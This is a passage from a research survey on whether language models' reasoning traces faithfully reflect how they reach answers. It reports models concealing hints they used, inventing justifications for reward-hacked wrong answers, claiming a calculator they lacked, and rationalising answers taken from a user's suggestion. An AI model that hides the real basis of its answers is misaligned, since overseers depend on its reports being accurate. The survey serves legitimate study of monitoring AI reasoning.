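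The other kind of problem was to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The trace gives the best total for each square, which is the square's own number plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left. If those two totals are 20 and 56 and the square contains 61, its best total is 117. Changing the 56 to 59 should raise it to 120, but changing the 20 to 29 should leave it at 117, because 56 is still larger.

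Here a model that reads its trace correctly should give the same answer as before. Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by working out the final answer each edit implied and counting an intervention as successful only if the model gave that answer. Their test is better than checking only whether the answer changed, but it requires a task with a known procedure.

Edits succeeded less often in multiplication than in the grid problems, and the most common cause was a shortcut. In one case the model had to multiply 7,967 by 1,000. Changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, as it should, so the model was using the carry at that step. But it still gave 7,967,000 for the whole line, apparently because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1 and didn't use the digit-by-digit working it had written out.

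When a question has no single right answer, a model doesn't need to repair an edited trace to answer correctly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that almost always appeared in the answers, Albert Einstein in this example. They then started the model's trace with a sentence that gave a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, one version gave the mild reason that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name, and the other was an outburst of hatred for human beings.

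The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without the added sentence. Adding the sentence lowered that share by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. The two Qwen models almost always left the item out, while DeepSeek-R1 still included it in 26% of lists after the hateful reason and 44% after the mild one.

The effect is large, but it shows that models follow an instruction in their trace, which is easier than using an intermediate result. The added sentence was an instruction to avoid a named item, and it can have the same effect when placed in the user's request. Hao and colleagues found that the model attributed the omission to the user when the sentence was in the request, but described it as its own decision when the sentence was in the trace.

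They then asked each model why it had left the item out. When the reason was hateful, the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of replies and otherwise gave explanations such as wanting a diversity of fields. When the reason was mild, they acknowledged it in anywhere from 14% of replies (Qwen3-8B) to 71% (Qwen3-235B). In this experiment, the trace was a far better guide to the cause of the answer than the model's later explanation to the user.

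Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether a model's actions follow its trace when the trace is wrong about the facts. Small Qwen models had to archive files without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of prompts that were identical except that a file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. The model wrote its reasoning for each prompt, and the researchers swapped the two traces.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, close to the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the facts in the prompt altered the decision in at most two pairs. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved the same way on these prompts, but swapping the reasoning had little effect on it when the file's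 lock had changed since the start.

When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the model's decision changed in just one pair. The rest of the trace still contained the plan that followed from the original statement, and the model seems to have acted on that plan. Someone who tried only this edit would have concluded that the reasoning didn't matter, but swapping the whole trace had redirected the model in dozens of cases.

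The model's reasoning also did more than supply correct facts. On a set of saved prompts, when Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a file without reasoning first, 49% of its attempts hit a locked file, compared with 6% after its own reasoning. Placing an accurate table of every file's lock status and location just before the command lowered the 49% only to 32%. Like an abacus frame, the table showed the current values but not what to do next.

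Outdated reasoning could lead to mistakes. In 75 cases, a file had become locked after Qwen3-8B last wrote that it was unlocked. Without new reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when its earlier reasoning was in its context, but in only 10 when it was not.

### Training on the wrong traces

These experiments all alter a trace after the model has been trained. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) instead altered the traces that models learned from. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as traces. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check whether each written step was valid.

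Models trained on correct traces solved more mazes than models trained to give only the path, but they sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Stechly and colleagues then trained new models on mazes paired with unrelated traces. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases did better on mazes unlike the ones in training.

A trace can therefore accompany better answers without containing a usable derivation of them. The extra tokens may help by letting the network do more computation, as rows of dots sometimes do. But the result doesn't show that models trained on correct traces don't use what they write, because a model trained only on irrelevant traces gets no benefit from using their content. Mouseli and Moayedi's models were trained on ordinary text, and giving them reasoning from a different episode did not reproduce the benefit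 of their own reasoning.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's intermediate tokens "thoughts" or similar words, because these imply that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take to solve the problem. They consider the metaphor dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

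A trace's resemblance to human working is no evidence that the model uses it that way. The maze models show that a trace can even be irrelevant to the problem. But sometimes a model does use its trace as a person would. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carried 2 to a 4 in the trace, their model added 4, as a pupil reading the same page would have done.

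## Experiments that read the model's internal activity while it writes

Editing a trace can change the calculation it is meant to test, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B when one copy of 511 no longer matched the other. Probes avoid this problem because they read the model's internal activity without altering the text or the run. They can help researchers find when the answer first appears inside the model. If it is there before the first written step, the model may be writing a derivation for an answer it already has. An answer that appears only as the model writes is probably being worked out along the way.

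### Reading the values of A and B

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for the answers to short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt fixed what the model would write. For this problem, it copied both equations, wrote "B = 5", repeated the equation for A, substituted 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and finished with "A = 6".

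Every value was a single digit, and the problems came in five levels. The last column shows how often a probe could read the final answer from Qwen2.5-7B before the trace began.

| Level | Example | Steps needed | Answer read before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | One | 35.8% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | Two, in reading order | 21.2% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | Two, in reverse order | 17.9% |
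| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | Two, plus an equation that the model doesn't need | 17.2% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | Three, in reverse order | 18.1% |

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of variable, layer and position in the text. A linear probe scores each digit from 0 to 9 with a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity, then picks the digit with the highest score. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 new ones. No sum, such as 1 + 2, occurred in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

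They counted a value as present from the first position where some layer's probe was right more than 90% of the time:

$$t^*(v) = \min\{\,t \mid \max_{l}\ \mathrm{acc}(t,l,v) > 0.9\,\}$$

Here $v$ is the variable, $l$ is the layer, and $t$ is the position, counted from the start of the trace. A negative $t^*$ means the value was readable before the model had written anything.

On level 3, the best probe read A correctly from Qwen2.5-7B 17.9% of the time before the trace and 100% during it (one summary table gives 97.4%). Kudo and colleagues repeated this level with eight other models of 3 to 34 billion weights. For five of them, probe accuracy before the trace was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes had learned only to guess the most common answer. In all nine models, B became readable as the model reached "B = 5", and A became readable as it reached "A = 6".

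However, the models had partly computed the first sum before they began the trace. At that point, a probe could read B from Qwen2.5-7B 50.5% of the time, and from the others between 29% and 67% of the time. On level 4, no probe could read the unneeded C from Qwen2.5-7B more than 44% of the time at any point, so the model may not have fully computed it.

Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, sometimes wrote a wrong value after a probe had read the right one. In one problem B was 4 but the model wrote 0, so the written value was a poor record of what the model had just worked out.

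### Where the written numbers come from

A probe can find a value that the model doesn't use, so Kudo and colleagues also patched Qwen2.5-7B on level 3. They took internal activity from a problem whose answer was 7 and inserted it while the model worked on a problem whose answer was 6. They replaced the activity at one equation and in four layers at a time, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model now answered 7.

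Patching parts of the trace often switched the answer, but patching the question rarely did. Each number depended mainly on the most recent place that supplied it. Patching "B = 5" changed the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", but patching the earlier "B = 2 + 3" did not, so the model was using its written result rather than redoing the addition. A probe could read B at "B = 2 + 3" in the question half the time, yet patching there had almost no effect on the 5 that the model wrote after "B =", though it had a weak effect in models from other families.

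Kudo and colleagues conclude that these traces are faithful. The successful patches are good evidence of causal dependence, and also of shared meaning, since the model used the number after "B =" as the value of B. The failed patches are less informative because the trace begins by copying the question, so a patch to one copy leaves the other intact for the model to use.

The problems were also very simple, and the worked examples determined every line, so the model had little chance to write anything misleading. Linear probes can miss values that the network stores in a more complicated form. Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed while patching, so they did not test whether the trace followed from something the model had settled earlier. They say this question is outside the scope of their study.

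A test in the paper's appendix suggests that the model could often have found the answer without the trace. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the level 3 problems when the examples led it to write only "A = 6". The format also affected how much the model worked out in advance. Before it wrote anything, a probe could read A 17.9% of the time when the model was about to write the full trace, 34.8% when it was about to write a short trace ("B = 5, A = 6") and 40.8% when it was about to write no steps. A may therefore appear late in the full trace as much because of what the examples taught the model to do as because the sum is difficult.

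### Answers that exist before the first step

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the opposite pattern on four yes-or-no tasks. The models had to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, and judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The five models had 1.5 to 9 billion weights and were trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length.

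Their probe read the activity at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. They averaged this activity separately over the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. A new question got a higher score the more closely its activity pointed in that direction.

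They measured success by the chance that the probe would score a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with two tests in which they replaced the trace.

| Task | Probe score before the trace | Accuracy without and with steps | Answer changed by "..." as the trace | Answer changed by a misleading trace |
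|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2%, 87.0% | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 78.4%, 88.6% | 10% | 36% |
| Social norms | 0.998 | 87.0%, 86.4% | 0% | 14% |
| Sport | 0.961 | 79.6%, 87.0% | 10% | 42% |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction in all five models. On anachronisms it was perfect for Qwen2.5-7B, although writing out steps appeared to raise the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. The gain may have come from the prompt, since the worked examples included reasoning only when the model was also supposed to reason.

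Even when a model's internal activity showed a strong leaning towards one answer before it wrote anything, the trace could still change that answer. On questions about anachronisms, Qwen2.5-7B almost always kept its answer when the trace was just an ellipsis, but usually switched when the trace made a bad argument for the opposite answer.

Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answer by altering the model's internal activity. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to push the model towards "yes" or "no". This often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than pushes of the same size in random directions. The trace sometimes changed to suit the new answer. When asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, one model wrote that Messi was a basketball player. In another case, a model correctly wrote that limes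 were the cheapest fruit but then rejected the statement that they were.

Another language model sorted a sample of 200 traces that led to reversed answers. It found only a false premise in 47, only a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises in 40, and both faults in 108. Many of these traces were incoherent, so some of the reversals probably came from damage to the model's reasoning. The push also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have changed the answer directly. The experiment shows that a model can invent reasons for an answer imposed on it, but not that it often does so in ordinary use.

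GPT-OSS-20B was the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its answers were harder to predict from its internal activity than the other models' answers on every task except anachronisms, and steering that activity had almost no effect on them. They suspect that reasoning models do more of the deciding within the trace, but they acknowledge that their method may not suit such models.

### Easy and hard questions

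*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

They tried to predict the model's final choice from unfinished traces in three ways. The first was a probe that read the model's internal activity. The second was a forced answer, for which they stopped the model and made it choose at once. The third was a monitor, another language model that read only the text and could reply that the text did not yet point to an answer.

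Linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance here. Boppana and colleagues had more success with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position in the text so far. This is a reason to be cautious about Kudo and colleagues' low scores, because their probes might have missed an answer spread over several positions. But their fixed format let them train a probe for each position, which isn't possible when traces vary in length and wording.

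On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, which is harder, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose during a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch between that model's text and its internal activity was noticeable even on hard questions.

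They call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the trace began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

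The probe's early prediction can change even when its confidence is high. On a question about the output of a line of code in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to the right answer at around the same time, so a reader of the trace could see what had changed the model's answer.

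Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They infer that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe finds large shifts, which is hard to square with a difference of about two to one. They also found no consistent order between the shifts and the written changes. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after a shift on the easier questions, but in GPT-OSS-120B the written change tended to come first.

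"Performative" may also be too harsh for some of these traces. A person with a favourite answer might still check the other three options, and the monitor could score only what the text had committed to. But a trace that presents the question as open when the model strongly favours one option leaves out that preference. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95% confident cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the text it cut had no effect on whether the answer was right.

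### Why the answer comes early or late

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. Models had answers early when they could recall a fact or make a familiar judgement, and later when they had to combine several results. The same model could show both patterns on different questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the full DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable almost at once, while early readings of the answer from a version with 1.5 billion weights were near chance. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the model can't have finished it before it starts writing.

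A model can also have part of a solution early and the rest late. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates setting up a problem from doing the arithmetic. If someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, setting up the problem means finding the expression 12 × (50/60), and doing the arithmetic means calculating that it equals 10.

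The researchers tested four models with and without written steps. The steps raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 percentage points on whole problems and 58.7 points on the arithmetic alone, but by only 17.6 points when the models had to give the expression and 6.7 points when the problem used letters instead of numbers. A model may therefore have identified the necessary sums before it starts writing, but still need the text to do them.

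Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B solved most of the level 3 problems without steps and still computed the answer late when it wrote a full trace. The probes' targets may explain part of the difference, since a leaning towards "yes" is easier to detect than the exact value of a sum. Training probably matters too, as the results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest. The studies used different tasks, answer formats and models, so they can't show how much each contributes.

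### A real calculation, a guess and a backward calculation

Researchers use probes to look for values they have chosen beforehand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace whole calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of the network, and this substitute was made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They mapped how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, then tested the map by suppressing or boosting some of the features in the real model.

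In one experiment, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered, features for Texas became active, although the text never mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. It had made at least part of this inference in two steps without writing either down.

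They then compared three written calculations. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its features indicated that it worked this out from the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. The model seems to have guessed, though their method could have missed a calculation.

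In the third case, the model again had to find the cosine of 23,423 and then multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The features showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755.) Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. But in the square root case, it got 8 for the root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

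The model calculated backward, but its written working shows a cosine followed by a multiplication. The multiplication is correct, since 0.8 × 5 equals 4. The cosine value is wrong, but a reader who noticed the mistake still couldn't tell from the working that the 0.8 came from the user's 4.

These three cases are single prompts that Lindsey and colleagues chose because their method worked on them. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also treats attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on the user's answer. The cases show that each kind of working can occur, but they don't show how common any of them is.

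In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein studied language models' internal activity on up to 1,000 school mathematics problems. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express this activity as a few active features from a large set. They then patched features from a run with a step-by-step prompt into a run with a direct prompt. This made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-weight version.

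Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting makes the reasoning of a large enough model more faithful, but their experiment can't establish this. They read the model's activity only at the last token of the input and in one early layer, so they didn't follow the model through its written steps. The step-by-step prompt also included three worked examples that the direct prompt lacked, and any useful information in them could have raised the probability of the answer. Features picked at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts, which makes it even harder to tell what the patch transferred.

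### How the model adds 36 and 59

Even when a model uses its written steps, it produces each one through at least one forward pass that the reader can't see. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to give the answer at once. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

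When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation, and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that it cannot describe.

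The model gave this explanation after the answer, so it isn't an example of an unfaithful reasoning trace. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might well have used that working to get the answer. But a trace for a longer problem could easily contain the line "36 + 59 = 95", and the model could produce that line by the same two paths. The later steps might depend entirely on the written 95, but the text would not show the approximate sum or the lookup of the last digit that produced it.

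The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also turns up when no sum appears in the text. It helped the model complete a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.

Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B solves simple word problems in stages within a single pass. The operation, such as addition, became identifiable at the last position in layers 13 and 14. The numbers reached that position in layers 15 and 16, and the network computed the result from about layer 18. When the researchers patched in activity from a problem about *x* − *y*, the model answered 2 instead of 8 to a problem that called for 5 + 3. If the model writes only its answer, the text shows none of these stages.

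An abacus shows more of the work of adding 36 and 59 than the model's written sum does. The beads go from 36 to 86, then to 96 when the operator adds ten in place of nine, and then to 95 when the operator takes one away. An onlooker has to supply only the rule that 9 is 10 − 1. A reader of "36 + 59 = 95" can check that the sum is right, but might wrongly assume that the model carried a 1. If the model made a mistake, that reader could look for the cause in the wrong place. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a fault in the model's last-digit path might give 94 or 96.

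## Tests of what the trace leaves out, in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Lindsey and colleagues had to map a network's features to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer of 4. Researchers can catch some omissions of this kind from the text alone by planting a hint in the question, seeing whether the answer moves towards it, and checking whether the trace mentions it.

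### The hint test

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers B, or switches to D, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced the answer, and look for the professor in the trace. The disclosure rate is

$$D = \frac{N_{\text{acknowledged}}}{N_{\text{switched}}}$$

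where $N_{\text{switched}}$ is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option and $N_{\text{acknowledged}}$ is the number of those whose traces acknowledge the hint.

This tests completeness for only one factor. Barez and colleagues point out that although a low rate is a sign of unfaithful traces, traces with a high rate may still leave out other factors that mattered.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models often then chose B, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%.

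In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented "metadata" that included the answer. Others involved something improper. In one of these, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

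Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the improper hints, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers thought models might disclose more if they had to rely more on their traces. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only the results. The disclosure rate at first rose by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

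They also trained models to exploit the hints by rewarding them for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of traces. They often invented reasons instead. In Anthropic's example, a question asks what increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish.

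Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace. When a question is too hard to answer without writing out the work, a model may be less able to leave out what it used. Real tasks also rarely include a planted answer.

### Newer models and the choice of judge

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, from nine developers or model families. The largest had 685 billion weights. Young gave them 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. The share of these cases in which the model disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose more.

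Young scored the traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent any trace without a match to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
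| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results for the professor hint differ so much because a trace can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as the reason for the answer. For example, it might include the opinion, then give other reasons for choosing the same option. A reader of this trace learns that there was a hint, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. Sonnet's stricter question is closer to what completeness requires, but it also depends more on the judge's interpretation.

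Disclosure rates depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study, 59% in an experiment by Chua and Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the gap with Anthropic's figure. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving no influence for the trace to disclose.

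Whether a hint helps or harms the answer may also matter. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint may let the model write a sound derivation without mentioning it, whereas a harmful one conflicts with the rest of the working. If so, tests that use hints with wrong answers could overstate how complete traces are when the hint is helpful.

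### Questions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests models with prompts that contain no hints. The models answer pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether one film came out later than another and the same question with the films reversed. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself, even if each trace looks reasonable.

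Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it argued that places so far apart aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

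Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful when the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The second condition was meant to exclude ordinary gaps in knowledge.

| Model | Pairs flagged |
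|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Rates in earlier versions of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. That can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but 2% is several times DeepSeek-R1's rate, so ambiguous questions may account for some or all of R1's few flagged pairs.

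In the flagged traces, the models often changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in the two versions of a question. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might lead a model to recall different facts, so the trace could be a faithful record of faulty recall. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model used the same facts in both versions and changed its argument, as Gemini did with "south". Probes also detected part of the bias in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

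Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost perfectly on this test, with two flagged pairs, but in Anthropic's hint test it failed to mention three-quarters of the hints it used. These results are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs they asked about, while Anthropic divides by only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Reversing a question also catches only a bias strong enough to produce contradictory answers, so a model could pass every time while taking correct answers from a source it never mentions.

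Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* from 2 upwards, although the trace contains no such examination, and correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

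A reader who knows mathematics could see the gap in the proof, but couldn't tell whether the model had guessed the answer, remembered it or worked it out without writing it down. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

### The case against treating a trace as an explanation

In a 2025 paper that they have since revised, Barez and colleagues use this evidence to argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They object mainly to how much people rely on traces. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37).

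In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, while the trace reports that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the trace would look for a detection failure when the fault was in classification.

Barez and colleagues also doubt that better training will solve the problem completely, since a single line of prose can't easily capture parallel computations like Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths to 36 + 59. They admit that much of the evidence for this mismatch comes from small models.

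Barez and colleagues defend this standard, which might seem too strict because people also give reasons that were not their real ones. They argue that in critical fields investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on traces without any such check. Researchers can also inspect a network's activity in ways they can't inspect a person's thoughts, which makes faithfulness a more realistic goal for models than for people.

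They regard a trace that omits an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false", and think it can still be useful if other methods support it. But they call a trace "actively misleading" when it gives other reasons for an answer that a planted hint decided.

### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava dispute that last judgement in a reply published in July 2026, because they regard such traces as incomplete rather than false. They first ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces left out the hint.

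They then replaced each of these traces with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also made the models unlearn individual steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

These tests check whether the answer depends causally on the trace, while the hint test checks whether the trace is complete. The results show that many of the flagged traces influenced the answer, but they don't show that a reader could have learned from those traces why the model chose it.

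Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from combining questions and traces that didn't originally belong together. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model wrote for them. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

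The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by the trace it wrote with the hint. If the hinted answer becomes more probable, the trace must carry some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the hinted answer became more probable in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor.

So these traces influenced the model's answer, but a one-sided argument would do that too. If the professor's opinion leads the model to argue for C, the argument will make C more likely, and the reader still won't know why the model argued for C and not B. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. In those cases the model seems to have taken the answer mostly from the metadata and written reasons to support it, much as Barez and colleagues describe.

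Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models mention hints more often if they have more chances. They generated 128 traces for each question and kept the $n$ whose answers had switched to the hint. If $c$ of these mention the hint (here $c$ is a count), the chance that a random selection of $k$ traces includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor hint and 16 traces, this figure came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many omissions come from compression, and in their abstract they blame tight token limits.

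But $k$ is the number of traces, not their length, so no trace had any more room to mention the hint. The chance of finding at least one disclosure also rises with $k$ whenever disclosure happens occasionally. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, then 16 traces give

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

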